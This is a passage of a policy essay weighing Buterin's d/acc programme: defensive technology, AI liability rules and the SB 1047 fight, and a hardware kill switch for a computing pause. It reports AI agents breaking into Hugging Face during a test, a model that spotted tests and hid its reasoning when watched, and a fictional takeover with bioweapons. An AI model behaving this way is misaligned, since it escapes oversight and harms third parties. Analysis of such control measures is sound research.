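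Nobody has shown that AI will grow like this, and the physical limits on computation that Verdon cites are a reason to doubt it could happen overnight. Still, the accelerationist answer depends on the rivals staying closely matched.

### Where Buterin disagrees with the safety movement

Buterin is much less sure than many people in the safety movement that a leading AI could easily kill everyone. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a system called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost the whole population with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that *AI 2027* makes the leading AI immensely powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though it also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He calls this kind of doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes.

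Buterin gives some rough numbers for disease. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, rapid testing that lets infected people know to stay at home by a factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold cut. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a cut that large would bring the number down to one or below and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin's range starts at a tenfold cut, which measles would survive. The 18-fold figure also holds only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, and if nearly everybody adopts all of them.

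He wants defences good enough that an AI's biological attack might partly fail, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might then decide not to risk attacking. He doesn't claim that humans would come through a biological war with an AI unharmed.

For this to work, local authorities that the leading AI does not control would have to run physical security. The leading AI would also have to be unable to hack everybody's defences at once, or to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin is optimistic about preventing hacking because he thinks that if everyone has access to an AI that finds bugs, developers will use it to fix their software before release. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that works on their behalf and can advise them, even if it is slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate them.

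Buterin assumes here that somebody else's AI will stay close to the leader's, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that small leads turn into large ones. Another gap in the argument is that the leading AI systems in the scenario have joined forces, so the systems people would ask for better defences might build bad ones on purpose.

He avoids this problem by treating the gap between the leader and everyone else as something people can change. This leads him to some conclusions that accelerationists should like. He argues that hostility to open-source AI becomes more dangerous, as does the belief that well-meaning people should join a leading company to help it win. He wants more effort to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", which means making people harder to hurt instead of giving one power the means to watch everybody.

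### Which proposals need which premises?

In the table, "no" means that the proposal would be worth considering even if the premise were false.

| Proposal | Timing | Control | Harm | Delay | Reasons that have nothing to do with doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and clean air | No | No | No | No | Natural epidemics and laboratory leaks |
| Secure software | No | No | No | No | Criminals and hostile states that exploit bugs |
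| Tools for public information | No | No | No | No | Scams, rumours and political mistrust |
| Liability | No | No | No | No | Ordinary injuries and losses that somebody has to pay for |
| Soft pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None strong enough to justify the cost |

The case for the defensive technologies is stronger if superintelligence is a long way off. Buterin told 80,000 Hours it was fair to criticize his list as mattering enormously to someone who expects superintelligence in 50 years but looking pointless to someone who expects it in five. He replied that people should work across the whole range of possible dates, and that even those who want more time need to know what they would use it for. The progress he listed in January 2025 for the previous year included open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes,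 all of which would be useful even if AI never improved.

Liability is a less clear case because Buterin came to it from premises about AI doom, in answer to critics from the safety side. But courts made people pay for the damage their products do long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and the same reasoning applies to an AI system that gives dangerous medical advice or loses a customer's savings. If anything, liability is better suited to a world where AI doesn't threaten extinction. No lawsuit could follow an extinction, and since a company can lose only what it owns, the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to avoid harms far larger than that.

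The soft pause is different because it would cost so much. Switching off nearly all of the world's industrial computing power makes sense only if all the premises hold:

- If superintelligence were far away, cheaper measures would have time to work.
- If people could keep control of it, governments could make rules for the people in charge.
- If the harm were reversible, society could make mistakes and correct them, as it has with most technologies.
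- If delay did not make anyone safer, the world would pay the cost for nothing.

Someone could replace the fear of losing control of AI with the fear that people will use it to commit a vast atrocity, but they would still need the other three. Fear of a surveillance state would not be enough, because a temporary cut would leave the same people in charge of the machines when it ended.

Building the means to pause requires less justification than using them. Many people buy a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire, and someone who thought the premises merely possible could likewise support a pause button. An accelerationist might accept this reasoning and still oppose the button on the grounds that governments would misuse it. But that objection is about power, and it would apply even if Buterin were right that AI could end humanity.

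### Resilience without the premises

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent sceptics of AI doom, recommend much of what Buterin wants. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but that people can keep it under control and the transformation will probably take decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. This last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

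Since nobody can predict exactly which harms AI will cause, Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, meaning better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They would put many of the defences outside the AI system. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't easily distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would have email filters and web browsers stop the fraud. They also oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a small number of companies.

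Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write is close to Buterin's own view, but they disagree with him about superintelligence and therefore about the soft pause, which would cut the world's computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard loss of control to a superintelligence as too speculative to justify drastic restrictions, so they would have no reason to make such a cut.

Their argument depends on how fast people adopt AI, so rapid gains in what the systems can do don't refute it. The agent incidents are a bigger problem for the argument, because the agents got out while their developers were testing them, and slow adoption by customers doesn't protect against that. The case for resilience still holds, since better security would help against a runaway agent as much as against a human thief.

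An accelerationist can therefore support almost everything Buterin wants to build and still think that doom is nonsense. Andreessen could pay for air filters without changing his mind about extinction, and Hanson could support secure software with a p(doom) below 1%. The charge is right about the soft pause and partly right about Buterin's wish to be unusually careful with superintelligence. He would have a reason for that care even if he saw no risk of extinction, because he fears that a few people could use AI to rule everyone else.

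When Buterin introduced d/acc in 2023, he argued that it would apply well "even in worlds where AI risk concerns turn out to be largely unfounded". That was reasonable when the programme consisted mostly of defensive technology, but it became harder to defend in January 2025, when he added a pause that would be a very damaging mistake if those concerns were largely unfounded.

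## What would Buterin's liability rules do, and why do accelerationists oppose such rules?

A liability rule lets people who are harmed sue whoever the law holds responsible and collect money for the damage. Nobody has to apply for a licence first, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Buterin likes liability because it is general enough to still apply when the technology changes, and he notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support it for the same reason.

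Courts use two main standards of liability. Under negligence, the injured person has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured person only has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, explains that the law applies negligence to familiar activities, such as driving, and strict liability to unfamiliar ones, such as using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, because it is harder to judge how much care the unfamiliar ones require.

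Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little financial reason to do more. Strict liability makes the company pay for those accidents too, so it saves money by taking any further precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The company also pays for accidents that no precaution could have prevented, which makes the whole activity more expensive. Buterin concentrates on who should pay and does not say which standard he wants.

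### Who would pay under Buterin's scheme?

Buterin starts with liability for users, because they decide exactly what AI does, whereas the link between how a company builds a model and how people end up using it is often unclear. He expects user liability to favour AI that works like a "mecha suit" for the mind and keeps responding to its user's wishes. Such a tool would not do anything catastrophic unless its user wanted it to. The user of a self-sustaining AI could be liable for a catastrophe they never wanted.

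He also worries that companies that fear lawsuits may keep their code secret, demand identity documents, watch their customers or refuse to serve whole regions of the world. Liability close to the point of use gives them less reason to do so.

The drawback of making users liable is that they may be anonymous or have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thinks people overstate this problem, because a developer's average customer is big enough to sue and will want assurance that the product is safe. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but user liability would not deter someone who wants to cause mass harm and never intends to pay. Buterin accepts that someone with more resources also needs a reason to take care.

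Deployers, the firms that offer AI as a service, and developers, the firms that build it, are easy to find and have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. The usual objection to deployer liability is that people can run open-source models without a deployer. Buterin finds this manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. If they turn out to be open, he says, deployer liability will achieve little but also do little harm. He gives much the same answer for developer liability, and adds that anyone who wants an open model to do something its developer disallowed must first fine-tune it (train it further), which slows them down a bit.

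Buterin bases these rules on a principle he describes as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it, perhaps 20%, for public purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers would therefore have a greater obligation to the public than one that gives the model away.

Buterin's most original suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophic. He calls the idea "very d/acc friendly" because it would give everyone who runs computers or biological facilities a reason to secure them. It would also make the victim of a break-in pay for the damage the intruder did. That is somewhat fair when the owner has ignored basic security and endangered other people. But a small clinic cannot be expected to keep out a superhuman hacker, and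 under strict liability it would pay even if its security was good. A negligence standard would suit equipment owners better, whatever standard the law applies to developers.

Buterin admits that the scheme as a whole has weaknesses. Lawsuits do not deter armies or anyone else who is effectively above the law, and he considers armies the most likely source of a catastrophe. He does not want liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from working without fear of lawsuits. He also expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Far more people could then cause serious harm, and most of them could not pay the damages.

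### The fight over SB 1047

The fullest accelerationist arguments against developer liability come from a 2024 campaign against a California bill. They predate Buterin's scheme and were not aimed at him, but many also apply to it.

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost over $100 million to train and, in its later form, models modified at a cost of over $10 million. Developers would have had to take safety-testing measures before release and would have been liable if they took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, had helped lead the opposition, which Brice (2024) called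 "a winning crusade" in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

His colleague Anjney Midha stated the position most plainly in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), saying there should be "zero liability at the model layer". He regards AI models as neutral tools, like databases, and compared the bill to making carmakers pay for every accident in a car that its driver has modified. He wanted the law to target malicious users instead.

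Midha's position is closer to Buterin's than it sounds. Buterin also prefers to place liability on users first, and Midha called in the same interview for more investment in defensive AI. They disagree about what should happen when the user cannot pay or when nobody meant any harm.

A good economic argument supports Midha's side. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between mistakes and malice. A maker can often prevent mistakes with a single design change, which spares every user from having to be constantly careful. Users can easily refrain from malice, while the maker would have to outwit an opponent who can adapt to whatever the maker does. By this reasoning, someone who tells an AI to write a fake report should be liable for it. The argument does not help a developer whose AI does harm that no user asked for.

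Midha complained that the bill would force developers to prove that nobody could ever use their models for certain dangerous purposes. A letter to Wiener from a16z (2024) describes a milder standard. By then, the draft required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm's better complaint was that developers would have to guess which precautions a court would accept, since the industry has no standard tests of AI safety.

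A negligence rule would require courts to decide how much care was enough, which is a serious problem. Strict liability would avoid it, but developers would have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Someone who rejects both standards is in effect arguing that the victims should bear the cost.

Wiener also answered the complaint about modified models. He said developers would not be liable for what a model did after someone else had significantly fine-tuned it, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

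Insurers would struggle to price the risk of open-weight models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. Midha said that no rational founder or academic would risk jail or financial ruin to advance the state of the art. The worry extended beyond accelerationists. In a letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for other people's misuse.

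Buterin disagreed that SB 1047 threatened open source, because its cost thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 was probably exempt. But the liability scheme he proposed in 2025 has no threshold, so an open-source developer would have to rely on courts to accept that it should not be liable for strangers' decisions. The objection is therefore stronger against his scheme than against the bill. Buterin could add a threshold, but then he would have to decide where to set it, which is the part of SB 1047 he came to dislike.

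a16z told Wiener that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already prohibits people from making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. It also complained that the bill would create new civil liability, since developers' contracts with their users usually limit what the users can sue for. But punishing an attacker under criminal law does not compensate the victims if the attacker has no money, and contracts with users don't determine how bystanders should recover their losses.

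Other writers thought developers were already liable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* argues that existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already required developers to take reasonable care, and that SB 1047 mostly clarified what this meant. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says that tort liability applies unless a law removes it, and notes that no law exempts software in general. If so, developers remained liable after the veto, and the courts were left to work out what reasonable care requires.

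Some of the criticism concerned penalties that Wiener later narrowed. When a16z wrote its letter on 2 August, the bill would have let the state's attorney general impose a fine of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a limit on civil penalties for violations that do no harm. According to Brookings, after the amendments the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, a change Anthropic had requested.

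The campaign was also about who had asked for the bill. *The endgame of California's anti AI*, a hostile commentary, attributes the bill to the baseless concerns of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" and says it punishes research instead of bad actors. Anyone who agreed had an obvious reason to distrust Buterin when he endorsed liability a few months later.

### What did Buterin think of the bill?

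Buterin was cautiously favourable towards SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In August 2024, Elon Musk wrote on social media that California should probably pass it. According to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* (2024), Buterin replied by asking what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights. He also offered a charitable reading, that the bill aimed to require safety tests and prevent the release of models with dangerous capabilities. The Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank reported that he liked the bill's category of "critical harm", which separated the gravest dangers from other bad effects of AI.

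CoinGape interpreted the same exchange as a warning that the bill would cover open-weight models. That reading is hard to reconcile with Buterin's January 2025 essay, in which he says he disagreed with people who called the bill a threat to open source.

By then he had a different criticism, that the bill was "overfitted" to the AI of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below the bill's threshold, and with newer models, more of the cost was shifting from training to use.

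a16z had attacked the thresholds as well, but for the opposite reason. It cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and argued that a fixed limit would soon catch large numbers of start-ups. Buterin's example shows a capable model escaping the rules instead. Both mistakes are possible with any fixed number, and this is a good argument for liability, because courts can look at the harm an AI did without asking how much it cost to train.

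### Why do some economists and lawyers prefer liability?

Markets do little to protect bystanders, who aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the developer, deployer and user of an AI system share its benefits while bystanders bear many of the harms, so all three tend to spend too little on protecting them. Liability corrects this by making the people who gain from the system pay for the harm it does to others.

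Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company's AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and other people bear the remaining 99% of the expected cost. If the company cared only about money, it would refuse to pay $20 million a year to remove the risk entirely.

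One remedy is compulsory insurance. Hanson would make companies prove they could pay before they take the risk. A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* suggests that the most ambitious AI labs should carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. In the example, $100 billion of cover would raise the share of the risk that somebody pays for from 1% to 10%. An insurer with that much at stake would also want to study the company's safety measures before setting a price.

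The other remedy is to punish smaller accidents more heavily. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes his aim as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Lawsuits would come too late after a real catastrophe, so courts have to act on near misses.

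Suppose that the company in the example also has a 5% chance each year of a much smaller accident with the same cause. If courts could take its whole $10 billion after the smaller accident, its expected loss would rise to about $500 million a year, which is half the cost of the risk rather than 1%. But this depends on courts being willing to bankrupt a company over limited damage, on small accidents coming first, and on the same precautions preventing both kinds. If the precautions differ, a company might learn to avoid the accidents that get it sued without reducing the larger danger.

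Hanson offers a formula for the extra damages. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI finds a way to improve itself very quickly, escapes its owners and kills everyone. He thinks there must be many near misses for every such disaster, and that the closer the miss, the more the owner should pay:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier greater than one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

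- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

If M and H are both $10 million and F is 2, the owner would owe $160 million for an accident with three warning signs and $5.12 billion for one with all eight. Hanson would make this liability strict, because nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent a foom.

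Hanson is less worried about AI doom than many people and does not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. He proposed the formula as a compromise that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low. After an accident with none of the warning signs, the owner would owe only the fixed amount M on top of compensation for the harm. Yudkowsky, who is at the other end of the argument, responded that if such a regime were enforced worldwide, he "could see it actually helping". Hanson's proposal weakens the charge that anyone who supports liability has accepted the case for doom, because he has not accepted it and still designed a stricter rule than any in Buterin's essay.

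Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would bring it under strict liability. It also discusses a broad definition of foreseeable harm, compulsory insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination but would apply strict liability to only some AI harms. It would also relax the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, possibly including future self-driving cars, a change accelerationists ought to welcome.

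People who distrust regulators may prefer liability to licensing because no official has to decide which models may exist. But compulsory insurance can come close to a licence, since a company that no insurer will cover cannot operate. Smaller firms would also find the required insurance harder to afford. The LessWrong post describes an initial view of Hanson's plan as almost a total ban on human-level AI, but concludes that it would be a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. Accelerationists could reasonably share the initial view.

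### The Hugging Face case

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the models behind them. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

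Buterin separates the user, the deployer and the developer, but OpenAI was effectively all three. It built the models and ran them itself, for no customer, so it would have to pay no matter which of the three a court held liable. His argument for user liability also fits the case fairly well, since a company that has to pay for whatever its AI does has a reason to keep the AI responsive to its wishes, even during a test.

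The case is a bigger problem for Midha's position, because there was no malicious user to pursue and no third party had modified the models. It also shows a weakness in a16z's view of when regulation should begin. The firm told Wiener that regulation normally begins when technology reaches consumers, and that even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule that applies only after release would not cover it.

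The agents used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, according to an article from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. Buterin's rule would not have made anyone pay, because he limits it to catastrophes. If it had applied, the customer would have been the obvious defendant, and Modal might have had to argue about whether it counted as an owner or operator of the equipment. Hugging Face could also have been liable if the agents had used its servers to attack somebody else. A milder version of the rule for careless owners would have covered the open service and given people a reason to close such gaps before an AI finds them.

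At least two of the warning signs in Hanson's formula were present, because the AI acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks. Lawyers could argue about whether theft, deception and negligent monitoring were present too, and each one that a court accepted would multiply the damages again.

Weil doubts that present law would make OpenAI pay so easily. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully, because vicarious liability makes employers answer for what their workers do in the course of their jobs. But an AI is not an employee or a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Its best argument would be that they should not have relaxed the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that testing a less restricted model is useful and that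 the decision was reasonable given what it knew.

Extending vicarious liability to AI would help in this case but might fail in a worse one. Weil compares a nightclub bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door with one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The club is liable only for what the first bouncer does. OpenAI's agents resemble the first bouncer because they were still trying to do well on their assigned test. An AI pursuing a goal that its developer never intended would resemble the second, and the developer might escape liability for the kind of accident that worries the safety movement most. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, like that for people who keep wild animals.

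Even strict liability requires the victim to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not identify the attacker until OpenAI came forward, and a company that expected to owe several billion dollars might have kept quiet. Larger damages give companies more reason to hide an incident, unless the law also punishes them for hiding it.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Hugging Face chose not to sue, at least at first. On 31 July its head, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Law professors interviewed for the article thought a civil case had a better chance than a criminal one. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said a criminal case would require at least recklessness. He added that OpenAI could point to the lack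 of precedent, but later defendants would find it much harder to claim that such an incident was unforeseeable.

On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group filed in a California state court and accused OpenAI of failing to control hundreds of agents that the company knew were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the group can prove what OpenAI knew, it will have done much to solve the problem of proving fault that Weil describes. The group also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

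Attempts to make American software developers liable by statute have mostly faltered, although some states now have safety laws for AI developers. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. This uncertainty hurts both companies, which can't tell how much care they need to take, and victims, who can't tell whether a lawsuit is worth the expense.

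Another gap is AI agents with no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that suing companies does not help with such agents and proposes a credit system for AI instead. Buterin's rule for equipment owners would partly address the problem, because an agent without an owner still has to run on somebody's computers, and their owners would have a reason to find out what it is doing.

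## How would a soft pause on computing power work, and would it buy time?

Buterin would turn to the soft pause only if he became convinced that liability rules were not "muscular" enough. Governments would first build the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99%, then use it only if near-superintelligent AI started doing things that risked catastrophic damage. The pause would last one to two years and give people time to prepare.

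He thinks this time is worth more than it sounds, because a year in "wartime mode" can easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. That is probably an overestimate, since Covid vaccines took about a year instead of the usual decade or so, which suggests a factor closer to ten. Even at that rate, people could achieve as much in a two-year pause as in 20 ordinary years if they treated it as an emergency.

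### How would the switch work?

Under the simpler version, owners would register their industrial AI hardware and let the authorities verify where it is. One way to do this is to time the hardware's reply to a message from a server at a known location. The hardware replies using a key that only it holds. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the hardware is at most 1,500 km away, because light covers 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can delay the reply to make the hardware seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key.

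If governments agreed on a pause, inspectors would know which buildings to visit. Buterin's worry about a shutdown by legal order is that governments would start making exceptions, especially for their armies. His more advanced version therefore puts the switch inside the hardware:

1. Manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that recognises the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
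2. Each week, every body issues a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
3. The hardware goes online, collects the signatures and runs for another week if all three are valid.
4. To start a pause, a body withholds its signature, and the hardware stops when its current permission runs out.
5. To end the pause, all three bodies sign again.

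The signatures do not name any particular machine, so the bodies must authorise every machine or none. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the hardware also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain. This would prevent the bodies from announcing a pause and secretly passing their signatures to a favoured army, because any signatures that worked for the army would be public and would work for everybody else.

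All the covered machines would stop together, so the size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's computing power the scheme covered, not on governments picking a figure between 90 and 99%. Buterin leaves out consumer devices because he does not want kill switches in laptops, and he accepts that some small countries may stay outside because he does not want draconian pressure on those that refuse. The bodies could still arrange a milder cut by signing only in some weeks. If they signed one week in four, the covered machines would run a quarter of the time.

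Buterin expects this design to age better than the training-cost thresholds in SB 1047, because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power across several generations of the technology. He also argues that hardware that has to go online every week for permission would be so annoying that governments would find it hard to extend the scheme to consumers. This argument is weaker than he suggests, because many people already put up with software that checks its licence online.

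### Why build it before anyone needs it?

Buterin wants the switch ready early because he thinks merely having it would do developers little harm. He preferred it to Senator Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres, and in his December 2025 reply to Sanders he also mentioned the objection that companies could easily get round such a ban. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he also emphasised the decentralisation of computing power.

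In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year halt to the construction of data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, while the state works out standards for them, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). A ban like this leaves every existing machine running. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles each year, a one-year worldwide ban on construction would leave it at half the level it would otherwise have reached. Buterin's switch would cut the existing stock to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. A ban in a single state does far less than either, because companies can build somewhere else.

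The switch would take years to become effective, though, because the hardware companies already own does not contain it. Suppose all new hardware had the trusted chip from today and nobody retired old machines. If the total stock doubled each year, the scheme would cover 90% of it after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. If the stock tripled each year, those times would fall to 2.1 and 4.2 years. Retiring old machines would shorten the wait, but designing the chip and persuading manufacturers to use it would lengthen it.

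This is far too slow for some of the people who most want a pause. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to 12 months, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he is right, only legal orders could be ready in time, and they would come with all the exceptions that Buterin wanted to avoid. The switch makes more sense on Buterin's forecast, which allows for much later dates.

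Somebody would also have to recognise when to use a soft pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes researchers' safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was in a test. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released the model anyway.

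Buterin's plan relies on warning signs, but an AI that behaves well whenever it notices a test may not give any. And although the break-in at Hugging Face was a clear warning, few people would have switched off nearly all of the world's AI hardware because of it. Buterin does not say what evidence would be enough to justify a pause.

The switch has a clear advantage over leaving the decision to companies, because withholding a signature would stop every covered company at once and none of them would have to trust the others. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, but it says in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar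 protections.

### Could someone abuse or break the switch?

Requiring all three signatures makes the hardware hard to run without permission, since a thief who wanted to get around a pause would need all three keys. But it also lets any one of the three bodies shut down most of the world's AI by not signing. A government that took control of one body, or a hacker who kept it offline, could do the same. A country that depended less on AI than its enemy did might find this useful in a war.

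Accidental shutdowns would be a problem too. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in one week out of 1,000. The three bodies issue 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 14%. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would be under 0.02%. But then a pause would need two bodies to refuse, and a thief would need only two keys instead of three.

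A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidents, but it would also delay a real pause, and the delay is already uncomfortably long. Buterin hopes that cutting computing power could decide a "fast-paced battle" between people and a runaway AI. If the AI escaped the day after the bodies had signed, the hardware would keep running for another six days. Signing every day would shorten that delay but create more chances for something to go wrong.

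Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, rejected kill switches in August 2025, saying that a built-in control would help hackers and hostile states. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Officials would have held keys to every device, but researchers found flaws in the design and the project failed.

Nvidia was not responding to Buterin, and it has a commercial reason to oppose anything that could deter customers, but the security argument is sound. A control that could stop nearly every advanced chip in the world would be one of the most valuable targets for hackers. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to avoid chips that an American authority could switch off, which is an argument for spreading the keys among several bodies, as Buterin proposes.

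Careful design could limit the danger. A part that can only check signatures and stop the machine gives an intruder less to exploit than one that accepts other commands or sends information out. Manufacturers could also publish the design so outsiders could look for mistakes before the chips went on sale. Research on hardware-enabled guarantees follows this approach. The aim is a chip that enforces an agreed rule and can prove it is doing so without revealing its owner's data.

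But such a chip sits in its owner's building, where the owner can spend years trying to defeat it. A hardware flaw would also be very hard to fix after companies had installed millions of the chips. An owner who found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until a pause began, when the flaw would be most useful.

American lawmakers have focused on the less ambitious half of the idea. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips under US export controls. The bill is mainly meant to catch smuggling, and knowing where a chip is does not let anyone turn it off. Buterin dislikes the thinking behind export controls, which he describes as "we trust our side, but not the other side". If limits are necessary, he wants them to apply equally to everyone.

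Governments also tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about such a long halt to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She admits that the opposite view seems so odd to her that she may be missing something.

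Grace has a good answer to the fear that AI would stay off forever, but she does not address the fear that a pause would run for five years instead of two. The signature rule makes a longer pause more likely, because all three bodies have to agree before the machines can start again, so any one of them could prolong it. Buterin does not propose a time limit, but manufacturers could fix this problem by building one in, so that the hardware resumed work after two years whether or not anybody signed.

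The all-or-none rule would prevent a government from using the switch to punish one company or country, because the government would have to shut down its own machines too. But this protection depends on the design staying the same. Once every machine has a trusted chip that waits for permission, making the next generation accept permissions for individual machines would be a fairly small change.

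### Would rivals cheat?

According to Coinlive, a social media user who strongly opposed d/acc told Buterin it was naive to propose such a cut without military enforcement, which the user thought clearly would not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. That is true, but it does not explain why a country would comply.

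Buterin himself makes a similar objection to slowing technology down in general. He argues that outside a totalitarian world, whoever "cheats" the most and finds deniable ways to advance will get ahead. He allows that restraint can work for a while and in some areas, citing the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation. A pause of one or two years is a smaller demand than permanent restraint, but the reward for cheating would be unusually large.

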